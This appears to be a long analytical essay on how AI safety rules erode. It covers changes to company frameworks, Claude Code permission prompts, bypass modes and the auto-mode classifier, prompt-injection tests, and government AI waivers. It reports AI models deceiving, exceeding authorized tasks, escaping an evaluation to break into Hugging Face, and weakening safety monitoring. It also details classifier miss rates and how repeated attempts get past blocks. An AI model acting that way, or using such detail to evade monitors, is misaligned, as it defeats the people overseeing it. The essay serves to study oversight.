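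People often discover what is wrong with a rule when they first have to follow it, so changing a rule at that point does not prove bad faith or drift. One test is whether the reason for the change would have been just as good a year earlier. Anthropic needed experience of testing every three months to learn that the schedule made teams rush, so changing the schedule looks like learning. It justified the change on insiders by arguing that people would be more likely to misuse a model by defeating its safeguards than by stealing it. Anthropic could have made that argument well before the standard applied, so the timing of that change is more suspicious.

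The prediction about learning is also hard to apply, because "qualifying" a threshold can make it easier or harder to reach. The biological weapons threshold became harder to reach in one way and easier in another. A model must now be able to stand in for rare experts, whereas previously it only had to help a team significantly. But the weapon now only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19, instead of far worse harm. In July, Anthropic specified that steady progress would not meet its threshold for automated AI research, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. This makes the rule both more precise and more permissive, so a researcher could count it as evidence for or against the prediction.

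The loss of the pause commitment looks more like a deliberate decision under production pressure than like NASA's gradual acceptance of O-ring damage. Anthropic argued that holding back on its own would not help, and published its reasons. This resembles the Defense Department's reply that it knew the risks of overworking its ships. Anthropic had not repeatedly broken the commitment and come to see this as normal, and it did not argue that earlier releases had gone well. The smaller changes to testing are closer to normalization, because Anthropic replaced a requirement it had failed to meet with one it could meet.

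Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that such an exercise can establish little. They write that revised policies and departing safety researchers are consistent with normalization, but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions, and that the full evidence exists only after a disaster. Engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure the damage, but nobody has an equivalent measurement for an AI model. AI companies are also more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing were. Barkett and colleagues also acknowledge that it is too simple to treat companies and governments as though they drift in the same way, as their paper does.

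### Restrictions that held

A framework's wording is also an imperfect guide to what the company does. Anthropic's old policy did constrain it at least once. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, while still unsure whether its models had passed the threshold, and it says the policy led it to build better filters. Under the new policy, Anthropic judged that it had met one of its non-binding goals nearly three months early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes the result, an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, which the company completed in October 2026.

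OpenAI gave up more. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized. OpenAI's competitor provision did not prevent it from holding back a model while its rivals kept releasing theirs.

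This is good evidence that a restriction can survive production pressure, but the pressure could have been stronger. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, because customers do not want a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. The delay was fairly short too, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Outsiders would learn more from seeing whether a company held back a model that customers loved but that failed a test for biological weapons.

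Anthropic then went further than its policy clearly required. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months earlier it had given up its commitment to pause. It has not stopped developing models, and in his essay Amodei describes halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wants to slow it down. A voluntary pause protects people as well as a compulsory one while it lasts. But Anthropic can end this pause without waiving any rule, so there may be no exception for anyone to review.

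### Strain inside the companies

Six days before that announcement, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The companies had found these models hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

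The report relies on what employees told a news outlet, and it does not show how common each view is. It suggests that warnings are reaching people in both companies, which is better than at NASA, where senior officials had not heard of the engineers' objections. It is less clear whether the warnings change decisions. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

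Keeping a model internal would satisfy a restriction on release but leave much of the danger in place, as Anthropic acknowledged to Axios. A release gives outsiders an occasion to ask what the company checked beforehand, while internal use can grow gradually without prompting that question. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already analysed, but it may keep using the model in the meantime. A month is a long time for this kind of risk, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from an internal evaluation at OpenAI and needed only a weekend.

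## Coding agents: permission prompts and bypass modes

A coding agent is an AI model that works on software by reading and editing files, running commands and using the internet. Its users may have to decide dozens or even hundreds of times a day whether to lift a restriction, while AI companies revise their safety frameworks a few times a year. Anthropic has published figures on how people treat the restrictions in its agent, Claude Code, and on what happened when the company handed most of these decisions to a second AI model.

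### How an agent asks, and how users stop it asking

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for approval before it ran most commands or changed files. This approval requirement is the same kind of restriction as the hospital's rule for its defensive AI. The prompt shows the exact command with a short description, and the user can approve it once, refuse it, or approve it and choose "don't ask again".

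When a user chooses "don't ask again" for a command, Claude Code saves an allow-rule in a settings file and applies it to every later session on the same project, according to Anthropic's documentation. An asterisk in a rule stands for any text. The rule `git log *` allows only commands that display a project's history, while `git *` allows everything the version-control program git can do, including discarding work. A rule that allows any Python command is broader still, because the agent can write a Python program to do almost anything.

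Bypass mode turns off nearly all permission prompts. Users start it with an option called "dangerously-skip-permissions", which Anthropic tells people to use only in isolated environments, such as a container (a sealed-off part of a computer). New users must accept responsibility in a warning dialog, which Claude Code doesn't show them again after they accept. Even in bypass mode, Claude Code asks before it deletes something like the user's whole home directory, and it refuses to make the deletion if nobody answers within two minutes. By late November 2026, Anthropic had added a setting, with "even more dangerously" in its name, that removes this prompt too.

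| User's choice | What the agent may do without asking | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Approve once | One command | One use |
| Allow-rule | Every command that fits the pattern | Until someone deletes the rule |
| Bypass mode | Nearly everything | One session, or all of them if the user makes it the default |

All three are exceptions to the rule that a person must approve the agent's actions. Like NASA's waivers, an allow-rule has no expiry date and nobody has to review it. The user who wants the work finished also grants the exception, unless an employer prevents it. Administrators can disable bypass mode for a whole organisation and write deny-rules, which block a command in every mode.

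### Approving almost everything

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before starting.

Like doctors' override rates, a 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. The figure for plans shows that the same people do object in other settings, but a plan gives them more to disagree with. Someone may reject a plan because they want a different design, without noticing any danger.

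The settings files are better evidence of drift. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had created an allow-rule for commands, and the share was rising by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic adds that 5 percent allow any command and another 43 percent have rules that have the same effect in practice. Nearly everyone with an allow-rule had given up most of the protection if these are shares of all users, or about half had if they are shares of the people with rules. Part of the rise may come simply from rules staying in place until people delete them.

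Anthropic also found that 62 percent of users had at some time used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a command, and that 25 percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Bypass mode was meant for isolated machines, but it had probably become an ordinary way to work for many people. These sessions had a person at the keyboard, whereas the container set-up Anthropic suggests is for unattended runs. Some of the sessions presumably did run in containers, as Anthropic recommends, and a few heavy users could account for many of them.

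### One dangerous command each

To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The researchers then gave the same commands to Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an action.

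The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the commands and the classifier stopped 89 percent. Anthropic's counts imply the following breakdown:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A tired or indifferent reviewer adds very little to an automated check. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If they had reviewed everything it allowed, the share stopped would have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

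Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. This looks like alarm fatigue, and it is hard to defend as reasonable disregard, since anyone who read the command could have seen that it was dangerous. But fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure, because even the early group approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. They may have arrived with a habit of approving, lacked the knowledge to recognise the danger, or not cared what happened to a project that wasn't theirs.

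That last possibility is the study's main weakness. A developer with a real database to lose might read more carefully. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether catching one makes people more alert to the next. Anthropic designed the study, sells the product and built the classifier that scored higher. The comparison also counted only missed dangers, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

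Anthropic's data from real work support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions that used the classifier. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they did. The result could also be misleading if the safety system flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode than in the other.

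### Fewer prompts, more interruptions

People can supervise an agent without approving each step, by watching it and stopping it when it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, suggests that experienced users move in this direction. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of them. By 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

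Anthropic concludes that experienced users are not necessarily giving up oversight, and that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The experiment with the testers makes the second conclusion hard to dispute, but the first is weaker. The Decoder read the same data as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often, and they still interrupt only 9 percent of turns, or about one for every ten they leave alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

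The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. These reasons suggest that people were managing the quality of the work. A correction may sometimes prevent harm, but Anthropic's list of reasons does not show how often that happened. The figures also describe experienced users on average, so they do not show that the people who turned off the prompts were the ones who watched more closely.

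To stop a bad command, someone has to be watching at the right moment. The longest turns nearly doubled in length in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and an agent can delete a directory in less time than it takes a person to read the command.

### What the classifier does

Anthropic released the classifier in March 2026 as part of "auto mode". Its article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit the project without a check, and sends riskier actions to the classifier. A fast first stage errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower stage reasons about the action and makes the final decision.

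The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's attempted actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to get an action approved. Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow-rules, which would otherwise let commands skip the classifier's check.

The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 from Anthropic's own staff. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, about one in six of the classifier's blocks would stop a dangerous action at these error rates, compared with one in a thousand prompts if users were asked to approve every action.

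In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Agents can make the same mistake. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had described agents taking routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

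Under the current rules, a user who wants to lift a block must name the action and what makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers one use. For example, "you can force-push" (overwrite shared history) is not enough unless the user also names the branch. Such a narrow approval is a far better exception than an allow-rule with a wildcard (`*`). Restrictions that users state in conversation are more fragile. The classifier will enforce "don't push", but the restriction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message.

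Some blocks are "hard denials", which the user cannot lift from inside auto mode. These cover actions such as sending code or secrets to outsiders, and organisations can add their own. To go ahead, the user must leave auto mode or run the command by hand, so an override is still possible but has to be deliberate.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The most doubtful actions then go to a person who may approve out of habit. That person might do better than the testers did, because the prompts are now rare, like the hard stops clinicians accepted, and come after a warning. Anthropic's August post gives no figure for how often users approve actions the classifier has blocked, which would be the most useful number for judging the fallback.

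### A cure, or drift made official?

Auto mode went from an optional preview to the default starting mode in less than eight months. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as a preview that Team customers had to turn on. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, except in a special configuration for health data, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026) reports that Anthropic renamed the mode that asks about each action from "default" to "Manual" on 3 July, six weeks before it stopped being the default for most customers.

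There is a good case that auto mode turned drift into official policy. Users had stopped reading the permission prompts, and Anthropic responded by removing most of them. It set out to test whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", so its standard was a practice that had already decayed, as with NASA's "acceptable level" of foam loss. Anthropic itself wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. It also had a commercial reason to reduce interruptions, since business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25 percent more proposed code changes.

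But NASA only relabelled the foam loss, whereas Anthropic replaced a failing check with one that did much better in Anthropic's own tests, and published the results before changing the default. The classifier's performance didn't decline over a long session. Auto mode may also reduce the use of bypass mode. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because the constant prompts were making engineers more likely to turn off the checks entirely.

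On this evidence, auto mode is an improvement for most users, and a large one for those who had been running in bypass mode on their own machines. But it permanently changes the restriction, because actions that used to need a person's agreement now go ahead unless a model blocks them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but they will now get less practice at reviewing actions.

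The change also shifts where drift can happen, from millions of users' settings to one company's list of rules. Anthropic has already both tightened and loosened that list. The classifier began with just over twenty rules for what to block, and by late November Anthropic listed more than forty kinds of blocked action. Over the same period, Anthropic began to let the agent push changes directly to a project's main branch, which it had originally blocked.

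It also relaxed the rule for unattended runs, where there is nobody to ask. Claude Code used to end such a run after repeated blocks. Now it refuses the action but lets the agent keep working. Anthropic instructs the agent to look for a safer route rather than a way around the block, and ending a long job over a few false alarms is wasteful. But suppose an agent tried four versions of a dangerous action, and the classifier had an independent 17 percent chance of missing each. The chance that at least one got through would be:

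1 − 0.83^4 ≈ 53 percent

Similar attempts would probably not be independent, so the real figure could be lower. Ending the run protected people against this kind of persistence.

### When no attack has succeeded

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents in December 2025. He was concerned about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file for an agent to follow. He argued that companies let models' output trigger consequential actions even though models don't reliably follow their instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. Because nothing usually goes wrong, companies become less careful or drop human oversight. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, endorsed Rehberger's essay and quoted its central claim that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust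 security".

The argument is stronger for attacks than for accidents. Foam fell from the shuttle's tank whether or not anyone benefited, so each flight gave NASA at least some evidence about the next one. An attacker chooses when to act, so a year without a successful prompt injection may mean that the defences work, or only that nobody has yet found an attack worthwhile. Attacks become more worthwhile as people give agents access to more money and data.

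Rehberger's charge fits a developer who has used bypass mode for months without trouble and takes that as proof that it is safe. It fits Anthropic's classifier less well, because Anthropic paid an outside AI safety company, Apollo Research, to test it by planting synthetic attacks in records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across the attacks, some of which Apollo had kept hidden from Anthropic, fell from 12 to 7 percent.

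Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. In bypass mode, only 0.09 percent succeeded on average against Anthropic's newest models. Most of the resistance therefore came from the models themselves, and the test is weak evidence of how much the classifier added.

Repeating one attack ten times also provides less evidence than trying ten different attacks. If each of the 72 attacks is counted once, zero successes are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a success rate as high as about 4 percent for new attacks of the same kind. Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. A determined attacker would tune attacks against the current model and would need only one of them to succeed.

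## Government rules for AI: waivers and urgent need

Anthropic could change how Claude Code asks for permission by releasing new software, but governments usually have to write their exceptions into public rules. One such exception covers AI in US federal agencies, another covers US autonomous weapons, and a third, Article 46 of the European Union's AI Act, covers high-risk AI systems. All three let officials put an AI system into use without a safeguard it would normally need.

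### Waivers for US agencies

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21 on how federal agencies use AI outside national security systems. The memorandum requires minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, such as a system whose output largely decides who receives a public benefit. Agencies must monitor these systems, provide human oversight and offer affected people a remedy or appeal, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Agencies had until April 2026 to document compliance. An agency that cannot properly reduce a system's risk must stop using it.

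An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices for a particular system. The officer must first assess that system's risks and conclude in writing that following the practice would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Neither ground requires an emergency. The second is easier to apply too broadly, because almost any safeguard hinders operations somewhat and the officer decides what is unacceptable.

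The officer is also far from a technical authority. According to AGORA's summary, *Memo 25-21* (2025), the memorandum tells agencies to prioritize innovation as well as governance and to remove bureaucratic barriers. Chief AI officers are supposed to promote AI in their agencies, so the officer who grants a waiver may also have to answer for slow adoption.

Agencies must track their waivers and report them to OMB, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. They must also publish each waiver with a justification, which is the best part of the arrangement because it lets outsiders judge the reasons as well as count the waivers. However, each agency publishes its own, so it is hard to count them across the government.

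A count of waivers would also miss systems that an agency has decided are not high-impact, which do not need waivers. Agencies must publish those decisions too, and a researcher looking for drift should count them along with waivers. If waivers fell while such decisions rose, the agency might only have changed how it classified its systems, as NASA's managers did when they declined to call the foam loss on STS-112 an anomaly.

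M-25-21 sets no fixed expiry date for waivers. The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum also had a waiver process, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so the process has already carried over from one president to the next. In June 2026 President Trump cited M-25-21 as a model for the rules on national security systems.

### Skipping the review of an autonomous weapon

US policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out, though news reports sometimes say it does. It requires senior officials to review them. The rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

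Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military puts it into use. Among other things, they check that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the weapon will break off the attack or request instructions if it cannot finish within the intended time and area.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive both reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to carry out the review later. Only four officials may ask for a waiver, and the same four share the reviewing, so one reviewer can ask the deputy secretary to let a weapon skip review by the others. In the Navy's submarine programme, by contrast, any of three offices can halt a certification.

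The waiver lifts the senior review but not the directive's separate rules on testing and legal review, or its rule that designs must allow for human judgment. A weapon with a waiver should still have gone through realistic tests, but no senior panel would have checked the results.

The directive also exempts many defensive weapons from the senior review. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles has no time to choose each target, so the Pentagon decided in advance that certain systems defending ships, bases and vehicles do not need the review. These systems must aim at objects rather than people, and an operator must be able to step in. Officials are supposed to document that a weapon belongs in an exempt category, and commanders may not use it outside that category without approval. Like an airline's list of equipment that may be broken in flight, the exemption lets specialists settle the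 hard question before anyone is under pressure. It probably also reduces the demand for urgent waivers.

The directive excludes "cyberspace capabilities", so even a military version of the hospital's defensive AI would fall outside it.

### What is known about the military waiver

Very little is publicly known about how often the Pentagon has used the waiver. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to go through the senior review. The outlet noted that this meant either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a review or that officials had waived the review for any that did. The Pentagon has remained "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

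Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) counts the waiver among the directive's "significant loopholes". This criticism of the wording is fair, but there is no public evidence that anyone has abused the waiver.

Congress has since made the waiver easier to monitor. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, as reproduced by AGORA, requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long officials expect the waiver to last, although nothing requires them to keep to that estimate. The notice must be unclassified apart from any classified annex, but the law does not require anyone to publish it.

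A count of waivers could still miss many departures from the rules. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which surveyed Pentagon projects that included weapons for recognising targets. Officials acknowledged that projects did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. This shows that people can depart from a rule without a recorded waiver. It does not show that any weapon skipped the senior review, because the guidelines are broader than that review.

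Another gap concerns software that recommends targets. The directive classifies a weapon as "semi-autonomous", and exempts it from senior review, if an operator selects the targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. The distinction matters most if operators approve nearly everything the software proposes, much as Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands. Trained soldiers would presumably do better, but a weapon could still be classified as semi-autonomous long after its operators had stopped making much of a choice.

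### A revision due in September

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the public version apparently still dates from January 2023.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, questioned whether the department could analyse the risks properly in so little time. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an adversary might provoke such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. Michael Horowitz, who led the previous update under President Biden, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). His argument is strongest for failures that endanger the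 unit using the weapon, because commanders have less reason of their own to notice a weapon that makes mistakes about distant civilians.

Annual reviews could be a good way to learn. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months and has to account for what adversaries are doing. But each review is also a chance to loosen the rule, and a rival's progress will nearly always provide a reason to do so.

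The duty to notify Congress extends to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot end it by issuing a new document. But it could avoid the duty by requiring fewer reviews, since weapons that no longer needed a review would not need a waiver either. The notices would then stop just when the standard had been lowered. A standard set by law would be harder to loosen. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill in June that emphasizes human judgment while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. According to NOTUS, the bill does not specify what that judgment would involve.

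### Article 46 of the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, developers of high-risk AI must complete a conformity assessment before anyone sells or uses the system. The assessment must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. AI can count as high-risk in areas including policing, hiring and critical infrastructure. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

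Article 46 of the EU AI Act lets a country's market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products, allow a particular system into use there before its assessment is complete. The authority can do this only for exceptional reasons of public security or to protect people's life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The permission lasts for a limited period while the developer completes the assessment, which it must do without undue delay.

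The authority may give permission only if it concludes that the system already meets the Act's substantive requirements. Article 46 therefore allows the assessment to be finished later but keeps the requirements the same, whereas an American chief AI officer can waive the safeguard itself. It is unclear how an authority could quickly reach that conclusion about a system whose assessment is unfinished.

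Police and civil protection authorities have a faster route:

1. They face an urgent situation, which means either exceptional reasons of public security or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety.
2. They start using the system without permission.
3. They ask the market surveillance authority for permission during or after the use, without undue delay.
4. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard all the system's results and outputs.

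The rule about discarding results gives police a reason not to invoke urgency on weak grounds, because they could lose whatever they found. But it cannot undo what they have already done with those results, such as searching a house. The emergency rule for methyl bromide is similar but caps the amount a country may use, while Article 46 sets no limit on how much police may do before the authority decides.

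The European Commission can overturn a permission. The authority must inform the Commission and the other member states, which then have 15 calendar days to object. If a member state objects, or the Commission itself has doubts, the Commission consults the country and the companies involved and decides whether the permission is justified. If it isn't, the authority must withdraw it. If nobody objects in time, the permission counts as justified. This puts the burden on the objector, who may know little about the case because the authority can leave out sensitive police information.

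There is no record of how well Article 46 of the EU AI Act works, because the duties it relaxes have yet to take effect. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as policing and hiring, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027. They also agreed to move the date for AI built into regulated products, many of which have their own emergency exemptions under other EU laws, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers made these changes openly, and one reason was that technical standards were late. Still, the postponement exempts every listed use for 16 months, which is much broader than any exemption a single authority could grant under Article 46.

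### How each exception could become routine

| | M-25-21 | Directive 3000.09 | Article 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A safeguard would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Urgent military need | Exceptional reasons, such as public security or protecting life |
| Who decides | The agency's chief AI officer | The Deputy Secretary of Defense | A national authority, but police and civil protection may act first |
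| Time limit | None fixed | None fixed, but officials must tell Congress the expected duration | A limited period during the assessment |
| Register | Kept by the agency and reported to OMB | Notices to congressional committees | Notices to the Commission and member states |
| Publication | Yes, with a justification | Not required | Not required |
| Later review | By the same officer | None required | The Commission can order withdrawal |

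M-25-21 is the most exposed to waivers that stay in force, as many of NASA's did. Publishing a waiver helps only if someone goes back to read it. Officers could also become less careful as they approve request after request from colleagues who all say their work is critical.

Officials could interpret "urgent" more broadly when granting the military waiver. Almost any weapon looks urgent during a war, and a rival's new drone could have the same effect. Requests should be rare because they go to an official as senior as the deputy secretary, but no independent body checks how that official interprets "urgent". Redefining the rules may be a greater danger. Officials could loosen the directive, or classify weapons as semi-autonomous because an operator still clicks "approve".

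Only EU lawmakers can amend Article 46, but national authorities could gradually loosen how they apply it by renewing permissions during a long assessment, because the article sets no maximum length for a "limited period." Reviewers in other countries might also stop checking notices closely after letting many pass without objection.

All three exceptions concern whether a system may enter use. None was written to let a system already in use briefly exceed its limits. Only the European urgent procedure lets people act before someone else approves, so it comes closest to what a hospital under attack would need.

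### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Pressure to lift a restriction can also come from a customer. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use Claude, but not for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted "full, unrestricted access". On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar military contractors from working with it.

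Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's most advanced AI is "simply not reliable enough" to power them, according to the Congressional Research Service. By that reasoning, Anthropic could drop its restriction on this use once the models were reliable enough.

The Pentagon argues that commanders answer for how the military uses force, and that a supplier should not have a veto. A defence official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". In his June memorandum, Trump made it policy that no company should be able to block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. The concern is serious because suppliers' safeguards delayed Hugging Face's staff after an attack, and a military unit might have no time to find another model.

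The same official said that a human operator had "always been in the loop". This is hard to reconcile with Directive 3000.09 (2023), which permits weapons that choose and attack targets without further human input. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that Hegseth's January memorandum on AI apparently removed the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. The directive still contains that requirement.

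There was little sign of an urgent need for the uses that Anthropic refused. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude, or any comparable model, inside an autonomous weapon. It did rely on Claude for other military work. According to NOTUS, the model reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order. The dispute was mainly about who may set limits on future use, so it is a better example of operational pressure than of an emergency.

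Courts have ruled both for and against Anthropic. In August 2026, a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The rulings concerned retaliation and supply-chain security, not whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets.

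The Navy uses its power as a customer to reject unsafe submarines, but the Pentagon used that power against Anthropic, a supplier whose restrictions it considered too strict. It then quickly signed a deal with OpenAI. Other AI companies can see that they may lose business by refusing the Pentagon's terms, even if they share Anthropic's doubts about reliability.

Trump's June memorandum added a further penalty by requiring agencies to end national security contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, which includes the rule that no company may block military use. An agency head may waive this requirement for at most one year, and must personally report the waiver in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not rule out renewal, but an agency that wants to keep a supplier with unwelcome safety limits still faces a firm deadline, while the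 Pentagon can let an autonomous weapon skip its senior review indefinitely.

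## A defensive AI's emergency override, worked through

The hospital under attack needs to lift, for perhaps an hour, a limit on an AI system it already uses. Anthropic and OpenAI have partly met this need by offering vetted defenders models with fewer restrictions on hacking.

### Models reserved for vetted defenders

Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which blocks or limits risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer of these safeguards and is available only to vetted users, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

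The first model in this line, Mythos Preview, appeared in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to release it generally, but gave access to about 50 organisations, such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. In June it added 150 more, in industries such as power and health care, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

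Anthropic wrote in its June announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, that no developer it knew of had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of the model's hacking abilities. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public with a blunter protection. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Fable 5 blocks some high-risk requests and sends those users to another model, Claude Opus 4.8.

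Since October, people who do security work have been able to apply for one of three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms. In the second row, "exploit" means a working method of attacking through a flaw.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it permits | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Two days |
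| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorized tests of systems such as power grids | None |

In six months, eligibility widened from about 50 chosen organisations to anyone who can prove their identity and describe suitable security work, though individuals can get only the narrowest tier. Anthropic normally keeps users' data to watch for misuse, and it may withdraw access at any time.

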